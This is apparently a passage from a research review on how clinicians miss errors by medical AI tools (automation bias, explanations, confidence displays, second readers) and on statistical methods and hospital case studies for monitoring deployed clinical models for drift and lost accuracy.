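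Later work supports the finding that experience helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 percent of readings, compared with 63 percent without the AI. The ratings of very experienced readers did not change. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice. Wrong advice often lowered performance, but in some of the studies clinicians agreed with it less often than with correct advice, so they evidently notice some errors.

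An AI can also mislead clinicians by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. This resembles the silent alerts in Boston, where clinicians received no prompt and had no reason to question its absence.

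| Study | Participants and task | How often the AI was wrong | Result when it was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, in Medical Economics | 20 primary care doctors, 18 message drafts | 4 of 18, planted | At most 35% caught each error | None |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* | 44 trained doctors, 6 written cases | 3 of 6, planted | Reasoning score of 73.3% over the set of cases | 84.9% with sound advice |
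| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family doctors, 260 simulated consultations | 98 of 260, the AI's own errors | 57% gave the same wrong diagnosis | 40% when they could not see the AI |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in Sánchez | 27 radiologists, 50 mammograms | 12 of the last 40, planted | 20 to 46% rated correctly | 80 to 82%, same readers |
| Eye-tracking study, in Sánchez | 10 screening readers, 60 examinations | More often than in practice, by design | 39% of AI-missed cancers found | 71%, same readers without AI |
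| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | 9 readers, 20 brain scans | 10 of 20, false marks | 23% called unremarkable (inexperienced readers) | 63%, same readers without AI |

### Explanations

If clinicians miss errors because they cannot see how the AI reached its answer, an explanation should help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomised 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases. One group worked unaided. The other three saw answers from GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, as a plain diagnosis, as step-by-step reasoning, or as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's answers, which were wrong in 20 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the format.

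When the model was wrong, radiologists repeated its error in 25 to 31 percent of assessments if they saw a plain answer, 30 percent if they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 63 to 80 percent if they saw a list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

The researchers' figures give little support to their other conclusion, that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. They based it on the accuracy of the group shown the reasoning, which was the highest of any group and 12 points above the unaided group. But radiologists followed wrong answers about as often with the reasoning as with the plain diagnosis. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which could account for part of the gain. When the researchers kept only the cases on which every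 format was equally right or wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference.

Visual explanations have not done much better. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding a map of the image regions behind each prediction raised it to 88.5 percent, not a significant further gain.

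Some of the evidence is positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also found that clinicians relied too much on the AI when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Sánchez cautions that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, so they can persuade without showing how the model works.

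### Confidence displays and source links

A trial that deliberately planted errors gives better support for confidence displays. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so either could be responsible.

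The rating was the average from three language models of different families, not ChatGPT's confidence in its own answer, which makes it closer to a second opinion. Radiology researchers have tried a similar comparison of several models to monitor imaging AI. This method probably works best on planted errors, because other models have a good chance of recognising a mistake that a researcher inserted into an otherwise sound answer. If ChatGPT made the mistake itself, the other models may well share it, and the light would then be green.

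Without such a display, clinicians have to rely on their own doubt, and the evidence on how well this works is mixed. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were correct 62.5 percent of the time when the AI was right and 40 percent when it was wrong, but their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that examiners were less confident when they wrongly changed their decision to follow the AI. A system could flag such cases for a second look.

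Linking each statement to its source text should help clinicians notice errors because it makes the statement easier to check. Sánchez cites a review that recommends links over written justifications, but this is a recommendation, not an experimental result. Links should work best when a claim contradicts the record, such as a wrong laboratory value. They are less useful for omissions, because a missing statement has no link.

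### Training and second readers

Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to buy. In the 2025 Pakistani trial, wrong AI advice lowered doctors' scores even though they had received 20 hours of training. But Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so untrained doctors might have done worse.

A second reader costs more, but catches a good share of the first reader's errors. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had either an AI or one of five radiologists read mammograms from 220 women. Four other radiologists then reviewed the images and could see the first reader's marks. Over 1,760 double readings, these second readers corrected 20 of the 52 missed cancers (38 percent) and 193 of the 394 false alarms (49 percent).

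The second readers' odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague, mostly because they rejected the AI's false alarms. But they also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Knowing whether the first reader was an AI or a person also made corrections more likely.

The same trade-off between catching an AI's false alarms and rejecting its correct findings appears on a larger scale in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. The study used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS centres. AI replaced the second reader, and human readers settled the disagreements. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some correct warnings of cancers that doctors found only later, between screening rounds or at the next one.

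### From the experiment to the clinic

Participants in an experiment know that someone will assess their work, and most expect some of the AI's outputs to be wrong, which should make them more careful than usual. Biro and colleagues suspected that even the doctors in their study had become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, and people tend to become more complacent as automation becomes more reliable. Newer models make fewer errors than those in most of these studies, so clinicians may find the remaining errors harder to catch.

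Mammography gives some direct evidence that test conditions change behaviour. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI read a set of images with far more cancers than usual. They found a much larger share of the cancers than the original screening had, and raised more false alarms. People find a larger share of problems when problems are common, so an experiment with many AI errors probably overstates the share that clinicians would notice in a clinic where errors are rare.

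The usual objection, that researchers plant too many errors, is weak for AI scribes. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found a verified failure in 28 to 97 percent of the sampled notes, depending on the standard applied. Even the lowest figure is above the 22 percent of drafts that were wrong in the message study, though many of these failures will matter less than a missed ketoacidosis.

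Time pressure also differs between these experiments and routine practice. The Pakistani trial allowed 75 minutes for six cases, and Spitzer and colleagues set no upper limit. In simulations that *For the record* reviews, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing, and probably few do.

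Some evidence is more encouraging. *For the record* also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, so careful reviewers can remove most errors. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, a classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence that doctors notice errors, because a doctor who accepts a few wrong assessments among many sound ones would hardly change the overall pattern.

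For AI scribes, the most relevant measure is how often doctors catch the errors in their notes. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of deployed scribes measure documentation time and workload instead. A hospital could measure the catch rate itself by deliberately inserting errors into notes.

### The human in the loop as a detector

Many hospitals rely on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews each AI output before it takes effect. An issue brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, compares the change in clinicians' jobs to the arrival of autopilots, which made pilots supervisors of automation. At first, pilots missed warnings, trusted the system too much and lost some manual skill. Clinicians may lose skill as well. Sánchez describes four Polish endoscopy centres where doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of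 colonoscopies before the centres began using AI routinely and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the drop, but a reviewer who has lost practice will have more trouble seeing that the AI is wrong.

On this evidence, human review does a poor job of stopping individual errors. If 50 of every 1,000 drafts contained a serious error and doctors caught 35 percent of them, the highest rate for any of the four planted errors, more than 30 wrong messages would still reach patients.

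Clinicians, however, catch errors that no monitor would. A spelling check against a drug list could find the misspelled medication, but recognising ketoacidosis behind a plausible message about a stomach bug takes someone who thinks about the child, as five doctors did. The second readers in Sossavi's study found 20 missed cancers from the images alone, while a monitor that compares outputs with confirmed diagnoses has to wait for them. A single wrong sentence in a fluent note will not noticeably change any average that a monitoring team tracks.

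Clinicians are also much better at detecting a failure that keeps recurring than at stopping each instance of it. Suppose an AI repeatedly mistakes ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, a quarter of doctors notice, and one in ten of those report it. Each wrong draft then has a 2.5 percent chance of producing a report. After 100 such drafts, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.975^100 ≈ 92 percent.

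By then about 75 wrong messages have gone out. The calculation also assumes that doctors notice errors independently, which is optimistic, because the next doctor is likely to miss an error that the last one missed. If half of the doctors who noticed the error reported it, the hospital would reach the same 92 percent after about 19 drafts. But better reporting would not help with an error that occurs only once.

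## Theory and simulation: what performance statistics can detect, and how fast

A clinician who reviews one output at a time cannot tell that a model has begun to miss 40 percent of sepsis cases instead of 30 percent. Statistical monitoring can reveal such a change because it compares many outputs with patient outcomes. How long this takes depends mainly on the number of cases and how soon their outcomes are known, so simple arithmetic gives a good first estimate. Simulations add complications that the arithmetic leaves out. Researchers who simulate a failure also know exactly when it began, so they can measure the detection delay, which is rarely possible in a working hospital.

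### From metric to alarm

A monitoring team first chooses a metric. For a model that flags patients, two common choices are sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition. PPV is easier to track because it requires outcomes only for the flagged patients, but it depends on how common the condition is.

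A model's positive predictive value (PPV) can fall because fewer patients have the condition, even if nothing is wrong with the model. For example, a model might flag 70 percent of patients with a condition and 10 percent of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition, the model flags 70 of them and 90 others, for a PPV of 44 percent. If only 50 have it, the model flags 35 of them and 95 others, and the PPV drops to 27 percent.

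The team then sets a baseline. Dolin and colleagues suggest either a fixed minimum that the model must meet or the model's performance before deployment, minus a tolerable drop. Next, the team collects labels for recent cases and tests whether the gap between current performance and the baseline is larger than chance would readily explain. If it is, the team raises an alarm, and someone investigates.

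A control chart plots a statistic over time alongside a control limit, and an alarm goes off when the statistic crosses the limit.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 0.70 to 0.60 in a hospital with 40 sepsis cases a month. The model used to flag about 28 of them and now flags about 24. But a model whose sensitivity stayed at 0.70 would flag 24 or fewer in roughly one month out of nine by chance, so one month with a low count is weak evidence that sensitivity has fallen.

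Assume that the team knows the baseline of 0.70 exactly. It wants a 5 percent risk of a false alarm (two-sided, so it would also notice an improvement) and an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall. This chance is the power of the test. The number of sepsis cases it needs is

n = [1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40)]² / (0.70 − 0.60)² ≈ 172.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the power. At 40 cases a month, 172 cases take a little over four months. By then the model has missed about 17 patients it would previously have flagged. The test still has a one-in-five chance of finding nothing.

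Few hospitals know their baseline exactly. A team that has to estimate it from an equally large sample of earlier cases needs about 356 cases from each period, and the new ones take nine months to accumulate. Using a fixed minimum removes the need to estimate a baseline, but a model that starts well above the minimum can then lose a lot of accuracy before anyone tests for a cause.

Small groups of patients are much harder to monitor. If a group makes up a tenth of the sepsis cases, it contributes four a month, and the same fall from 0.70 to 0.60 takes 43 months to detect. Doubling the size of the fall cuts the number of cases needed to roughly a quarter, so detecting a fall to 0.50 in this group would take 44 cases, or 11 months.

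That is slow, but detecting the problem from the hospital-wide figure would take far longer. With everyone else still at 0.70, that figure drops only to 0.68, and detecting the drop would take more than 4,000 cases, or over eight years.

### False alarms and delay

A team can get faster alarms by accepting more false ones. The table shows this for the same hospital, assuming exactly 40 cases every month and immediate labels. The last row uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations from month to month. The model should miss about 12 cases a month at a sensitivity of 0.70 and about 16 at 0.60, so each month the chart adds the number of misses to a running total and subtracts the midpoint, 14. The total never goes below zero. While sensitivity stays at 0.70, the total keeps returning to zero. After sensitivity falls to 0.60, the total climbs by about two a month.

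| Rule for raising an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags 24 or fewer of the month's 40 cases | 9 months | 1.8 months |
| The model flags 21 or fewer of the month's 40 cases | 5.6 years | 4.8 months |
| The CUSUM total reaches 7 | About 8 years | About 4 months |

The CUSUM chart is better than the stricter monthly rule on both counts because it keeps evidence from earlier months. It still has a trade-off, since a lower limit would bring earlier alarms but also more false ones.

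False alarms also become more likely as a team adds charts. If a team runs ten independent charts, one for each patient group, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent. The team can set stricter limits to compensate, but each chart then needs more cases to detect a problem.

Alarm limits that suit one hospital may not suit another. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used CUSUM charts to monitor the gap in error rates between patient groups in synthetic data for 16 diseases. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on which simulated patients happened to be in the cohort than on the disease, so a limit tuned on one cohort failed to transfer to others. A vendor that ships a monitoring tool with preset limits would face the same problem.

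### Late and missing labels

Late labels add to the delay. The 172 cases in the sepsis example take four months to occur, and the last labels arrive some days or weeks after that. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a detector that raised an alarm when a classifier's precision (PPV) fell by more than 5 percent. The detector raised an alarm soon after the decline began when labels were instant, but raised none during the roughly 33-day simulation when labels were a month late, because almost no labels could arrive in that time. Many hospital dashboards that show "current" performance have the same limitation.

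Some labels never become available. Calculating sensitivity requires knowing whether patients the model did not flag had the condition, and those patients may never have been tested for it. Much operational work, such as scheduling, may have no agreed correct answer to use as a label.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five professional societies, says that radiology departments cannot determine sensitivity or PPV in real time and suggests comparing the AI's output with the radiologist's final report instead. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from the reports and compares them with the AI's predictions, and staff inspect the disagreements. The review warns that labels taken from reports can be wrong. They are especially doubtful if the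 radiologist saw the AI's answer before writing the report, because a radiologist who accepts a false mark creates a label that agrees with it. Automation bias therefore makes the AI look more accurate than it is.

An AI that reports scans without a radiologist removes even this comparison. For tools that clear normal chest X-rays on their own, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists re-read a random selection. If 1 percent of the cleared X-rays are abnormal, a department must re-read about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. It would need to re-read about 980 to detect a rise from 1 to 2 percent with 80 percent power.

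When only a few cases can be labelled, an algorithm can select the ones that would be most informative to label. Dolin and colleagues cite work showing that this method, called active labelling, can increase a test's power without invalidating its false-alarm rate.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many labels from another model. Imagine that a second AI labels 10,000 scans, and that by its labels the monitored AI is wrong on 8 percent of them. Radiologists also label 200 scans. On those, the monitored AI is wrong on 11 percent by the radiologists' labels but only 9 percent by the second AI's. The second AI's labels therefore understate the error rate by two points, and the corrected estimate is

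8 + (11 − 9) = 10 percent.

The method raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of the error rate exceeds a cautious upper estimate of the baseline plus a tolerance. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the team checks the results. A poor second AI slows detection but does not weaken this limit.

The guarantee holds only if the cases with true labels are a random sample of current cases, and patients who get a biopsy are not a random sample. The tests also involved general image classification, language models and telecommunications, not patients.

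Zhang and colleagues monitor the average error rate since monitoring began, so a recent failure can go unnoticed after a long good record. If a model misses 30 percent of cases for two years and then 40 percent, the average takes another two years to rise by five points. A hospital would need to restart the average regularly.

### Treatment can hide a good prediction

Labels can also mislead even when they are prompt and complete. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients and correctly gives each a 30 percent risk of deteriorating without treatment. About 300 would then deteriorate if untreated. Staff treat all 1,000 and prevent half of these events, so the hospital records 150. The model's correct predictions now appear to be twice as high as they should be.

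If there were also 100 events among patients the model did not flag, its true sensitivity would be 300 out of 400, or 75 percent, but the recorded data would give 150 out of 250, or 60 percent. This looks like a worse failure than the one in the sepsis example, but good care accounts for the entire difference between the two figures.

Halving the model's predictions to match the records would do harm. These patients would then have a displayed risk of 15 percent. Many might fall below the threshold for treatment, and more of them would deteriorate. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* explains that adjusting the average prediction can account for treatment when staff allocate it at random and its effect does not vary with risk. Neither condition is likely on a ward where staff use the model's predictions to decide who gets attention.

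Treatment can also hide a model's failure. If the true risk of those 1,000 patients had risen to 60 percent while the model still predicted 30 percent, the same treatment would reduce 600 events to 300, and the model would look perfectly calibrated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model with good calibration both before and after deployment is not useful for deciding treatment, and that a model can harm patients and keep good discrimination. For example, if doctors withhold an effective treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients do badly and the prediction appears correct.

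Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how large the distortion can be in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They left the model unchanged and increased the share of patients treated because of it. When that share rose by 16 percentage points, recorded sensitivity was about 40 percent below its true value, and recorded PPV was about 65 percent below.

Their correction estimates how many events the model prevented and adds them back. If the 1,000 flagged patients came from a population of 10,000, the 150 prevented events are 1.5 percent of that population, and flagged patients are 10 percent of it. The recorded PPV is 15 percent, so the corrected one is

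0.15 + 0.015 / 0.10 = 0.30.

In the simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. But the method needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, one not biased by unmeasured differences between treated and untreated patients. It also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient. A deterioration score that updates every hour and stays visible on the screen violates both assumptions.

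### Untreated patients and randomised treatment

A simpler approach is to monitor only the patients whom staff did not treat, since treatment has not changed their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when this is valid. Most untreated patients have a low predicted risk, so the AUROC in this group is a poor measure of the model's performance in all patients. Feng and colleagues instead monitor calibration. They use a CUSUM chart, with limits that adjust to the incoming data, to test whether the event rate among untreated patients with a given prediction changes over time.

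This works if either of two assumptions holds. One is conditional exchangeability, which means that treated and untreated patients with the same prediction have the same underlying risk, once the team has adjusted for other recorded factors that influence treatment. This assumption fails if a doctor treats a patient for looking grey and clammy and nobody records the patient's appearance.

The alternative assumption, time-constant selection bias, allows untreated patients to be healthier than patients in general, as long as the difference stays the same. Suppose that untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent had an event rate of 20 percent at launch, because doctors chose the sicker ones for treatment. If the rate later rises to 26 percent, both rates are too low for patients in general, but the six-point rise is real. The assumption fails if doctors change how they choose whom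 to treat, for instance because they have begun to distrust the model. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, where the event rate and the doctors' choices changed at the same moment, power dropped by 30 percent.

Clinicians' trust in a model can delay the detection of its failure. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 percent. When the model deteriorated mostly for high-risk patients, alarms came much later, because almost none of those patients remained untreated. When it deteriorated for low-risk and high-risk patients alike, trust made little difference.

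Feng and colleagues also ran the method on past records from 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, froze it, and started monitoring in mid-December 2019. They accepted a 20 percent risk of a false alarm, which is high. The chart began to rise in May 2020 and signalled an alarm late that year. The pandemic had changed who had surgery, and the anaesthesia department had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, so the researchers could not identify the cause from the alarm alone. When they retrained the model after every ten patients, the chart detected no change in calibration.

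Hospitals could avoid some of these assumptions by randomising treatment. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulates a model that predicts unplanned readmission, where the treatment is a follow-up appointment within five days. It compares data in which clinicians chose follow-up freely with data in which follow-up was partly randomised. For each, it tests three standards: adequate predictive values on average, adequate predictive values in each chosen patient group, and no overconfident predictions in any group. It also includes a naive chart that ignores the effect of treatment.

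The naive chart was the fastest to detect a fall in performance across all patients, because treatment had already made the model look bad, but it was among the slowest in other cases. Of the methods that allowed for treatment, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most powerful. Randomisation helped only in some scenarios and made little difference to this check. But without randomisation, the check relies on conditional exchangeability, which no hospital can verify from its own data.

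The checks on predictive values also require positivity, which means that every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment. This requirement is more likely to fail when the model is more accurate, because doctors will then treat almost everyone it flags. An alarm for overconfidence is also harder to interpret, because it may come from a very small group or from a model that was poorly calibrated from the start.

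Another option is to hide the model's output for a random set of patients. This gives clean labels, but Ansari and colleagues object that hiding the output may put patients at risk once the model is part of normal care. The objection is strongest for models that work, since a hospital has much less reason to think patients are worse off without a model that hasn't been shown to help them.

### Monitoring without labels

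If labels are late or distorted, a team can monitor the model's inputs and predictions instead. It compares a recent sample with a reference sample and tests whether both could plausibly have come from the same population. This can give an early warning. At Penn, for example, a team could have seen that the mortality model was flagging fewer visits before learning which patients died.

This approach is limited because a model's predictions depend only on its inputs. If a new treatment halves the death rate among patients who otherwise look the same, the inputs and predictions do not change, so no test without labels can detect that the predictions are now wrong.

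Label-free tests also need large samples. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. A test that combined images and model outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, while the AUROC stayed stable. When the researchers artificially increased the share of male patients, the test detected a 40 percent increase with 4,000 images in each sample. With 500 images, no increase came close to significance. A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000.

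The test's sensitivity also varied in ways the researchers could not explain. A 5 percent increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger it, but for patients over 65 it took a 30 percent increase.

In the COVID-19 result, the drift alarm correctly detected a change in the patients but gave no evidence that the model had failed. A hospital mainly wants to know whether its model still works, and by overall AUROC, this one did. Kore and colleagues reasonably argue that performance statistics are a poor way to detect drift and that a drift alarm should prompt a fresh evaluation of the model.

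Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed that a drift test can raise an alarm when a model's predictions have not changed. A neural network turns an X-ray into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes its predictions from them. The researchers altered these numbers in ways that left every prediction the same, so a clinician would have seen no change. A drift test on a compressed version of the representation raised an alarm in all six such cases, while a test on the predictions raised none.

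They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them, and ran two models on each version. The test on the representation raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases and the test on the predictions in 52 percent. The size of the shift in the average prediction was the best guide to how much the Brier score worsened, but a poor guide to how much AUROC fell. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes.) One measure of calibration improved under some alterations.

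Both models had scored below the study's quality threshold, but two better models gave the same result in the cases where the predictions did not change. A hospital should therefore monitor predictions as well as inputs, and collect labels when either triggers an alarm. If staff treat every drift alarm as a failure, they will spend a lot of time on models that work and may start to ignore the alarms.

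### A simulated monitoring service at two NHS trusts

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried several of these methods together in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. In a federated service, each hospital processes its own data and shares only summary results. The researchers ran past chest X-rays, 898 at one NHS trust and 564 at another, through two commercial AI products to simulate live use. Results reached a central dashboard in 20 seconds on average. At least one author is affiliated with Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

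The service monitored the images, the AI's findings and the readers' agreement with the AI, all without ground truth. At the first trust it marked 78 of the 898 images as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or artefacts. The paper says 90 percent of the marked images had real quality problems, but its breakdown covers 66 of the 78, or 85 percent. The total of 78 also means little by itself, because the researchers set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the same images, so slightly under a tenth would have exceeded it in any case.

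For each finding, such as a mass or an enlarged aorta, CUSUM charts adjusted for age and sex tested whether the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved. Four findings triggered an alarm, three for one product and one for the other, but without ground truth nobody can tell whether any of these alarms was real. Each chart had a false-alarm risk of about 5 percent, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. If each product had 20 findings and each finding had two charts, the 80 charts would produce about four alarms by chance.

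Four readers at each trust also accepted or rejected the AI's output on 180 X-rays over ten sessions. At the first trust, where experienced radiographers read in dedicated sessions, agreement with the AI stayed level. At the other, where trainee radiologists read around their clinical duties, the fitted agreement rate rose from about 70 percent to about 83 percent. The rise could be growing automation bias, or the readers may have learned when the AI was right. No individual reader's chart crossed its control limit.

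The study shows that such a service can run inside two hospital networks, but not how many failures it would catch, because the researchers introduced none and had no correct answers to compare with. They could have supplied both by deliberately introducing faults, for example by suppressing one product's positive findings from a known date, and then counted the days until the alarm.

The team also lost the image and AI results from the second trust, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and the team extracted that site's data too late. Under the same limit, a hospital that investigated an alarm two months after a fault began would no longer have the raw data from when it started.

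## Live monitoring of prediction and imaging models

Stanford Health Care monitors its AI systems in three layers: integrity, performance and impact. The integrity layer covers uptime and runtime errors, and Keyes and colleagues also include the side effects of changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT. The performance layer covers accuracy as clinical practice changes, and the impact layer covers the benefit to clinicians and patients.

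Each layer can catch failures that the others miss. An automatic integrity check could have identified the failed drug-classification service in Boston almost immediately, whereas staff took 19 days to find and repair it. Epic's model missed sepsis cases while the software was running normally, so that failure belongs to the performance layer. If doctors ignored every correct suggestion of hospice care, only the third layer would reveal a problem.

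Each system's monitoring plan at Stanford specifies which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act if they change, and what that person should do, such as updating, modifying or retiring the system. Keyes and colleagues warn that this is hard in a large organisation, where departments can have conflicting priorities and different definitions of success. Such disagreements are easier to settle before a metric changes.

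The plan also needs a baseline, preferably from live data. In *DEPLOYR* (2023), Stanford researchers ran twelve models without showing clinicians the output and found that live performance differed from their estimates from past records. A hospital using the older estimates as its baseline could mistake this initial gap for drift.

### Mayo Clinic's palliative care model

Since 2018, a model called Control Tower has estimated which inpatients at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, need palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed account of how the development team monitors the model with a web platform it built.

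Four team members took monthly turns, and the one on duty checked the platform every Monday and Thursday. The Monday check covered anything that had gone wrong over the weekend, and the Thursday check left time for repairs before the next weekend. Each check took 5 to 10 minutes if nothing was wrong, or 9 to 17 hours a year.

The analyst on duty first compared the model's predicted risks over the past two weeks with those in the training data. The next screen showed the same comparison for each of the model's 126 inputs, such as laboratory values and vital signs. It also showed how much each input mattered to the predictions, so the analyst could investigate the important ones first. Other screens showed each input's full history, its share of missing values, and the number of predictions per day. A day with no predictions, for example, would suggest a broken data feed.

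If the analyst found a problem, the team used a four-colour protocol to decide what to tell the palliative care staff.

| Colour | Condition | What clinical staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | The tool is working normally | Nothing |
| Green | A minor change, such as a new screen layout | Nothing |
| Yellow | Possible loss of performance, for example because the scores are a day old | Use the tool at their own discretion |
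| Red | A significant error, for example because an input is missing entirely | Stop using the tool until the team has fixed it |

The platform's most instructive catch was a gradual fall in troponin, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle. Patients were still having the test, but the laboratory had adopted a new code for it that was not in the training data. The team linked the new code to the troponin input, and their log records the fix on July 30, 2021. This is nearly the same fault as the one that disabled Boston's amiodarone alert, but at Mayo someone was looking at the inputs twice a week. (Faust and colleagues do not say when the laboratory changed its code, so the detection delay is unknown.)

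The log has 14 dated entries between August 2019 and May 2023. Thirteen are technical faults, including an expired certificate, a delayed overnight database update, and a server reboot that the team hadn't been told about. The team resolved most infrastructure problems the same day. Faust and colleagues assembled the log as a convenience sample from old emails, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. But it suggests that a hospital that can't do advanced statistics could still catch many faults by checking whether its data feeds work.

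The team could not measure the model's accuracy. They had planned a data feed to record which patients went on to receive palliative care, but other projects took priority and they never built it. They had to infer any loss of performance from changes in the predictions and inputs.

This makes one of their results hard to interpret. The average predicted risk rose by 0.005 percent a day, which Faust and colleagues consider functionally small. If they mean percentage points, the rise is about 3.7 points over two years, which is not obviously small for a model that gives most patients a risk near zero. Patients may have become sicker, or the model may have begun to overestimate their needs, and telling which would require data on outcomes.

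The hospital may already have had some usable labels. *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*, the protocol for a trial of the tool, describes an operator who reviews the model's predictions and records an assessment of each patient. The monitoring team could have compared these assessments with the model's scores, though automation bias would make the model look somewhat more accurate than it was.

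Staff also had to judge which alerts were false alarms. The platform coloured an input red if its history differed significantly from the training data at the 5 percent level. With 126 inputs, about six would turn red by chance even if nothing had changed. Faust and colleagues found that one analyst might dismiss a 5 percent shift that another would act on immediately, so the team discussed shifts by email before deciding. They considered it impractical to set a fixed cut-off for each of so many inputs.

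### Four systems followed for up to two years

Mayo's account covers a model that its team considered stable. Kopanitsa, of the Almazov National Medical Research Centre in St Petersburg, compared how four systems performed in validation, in their first six months of use and after that. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions over 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during that time, so any change in performance came from the patients, the data or the way staff worked.

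| System | AUROC: validation, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from CT and MR scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

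Calibration usually changed before discrimination did. After three months, the calibration slope had fallen by an average of 0.08, while the AUROC had fallen by 0.01, which is compatible with no change. The two measures have different scales, so these drops are not directly comparable, but the pattern is clear for the ward and sepsis systems. It is much less clear for the imaging system, whose AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall. A radiology department that monitored only calibration could have underestimated this decline.

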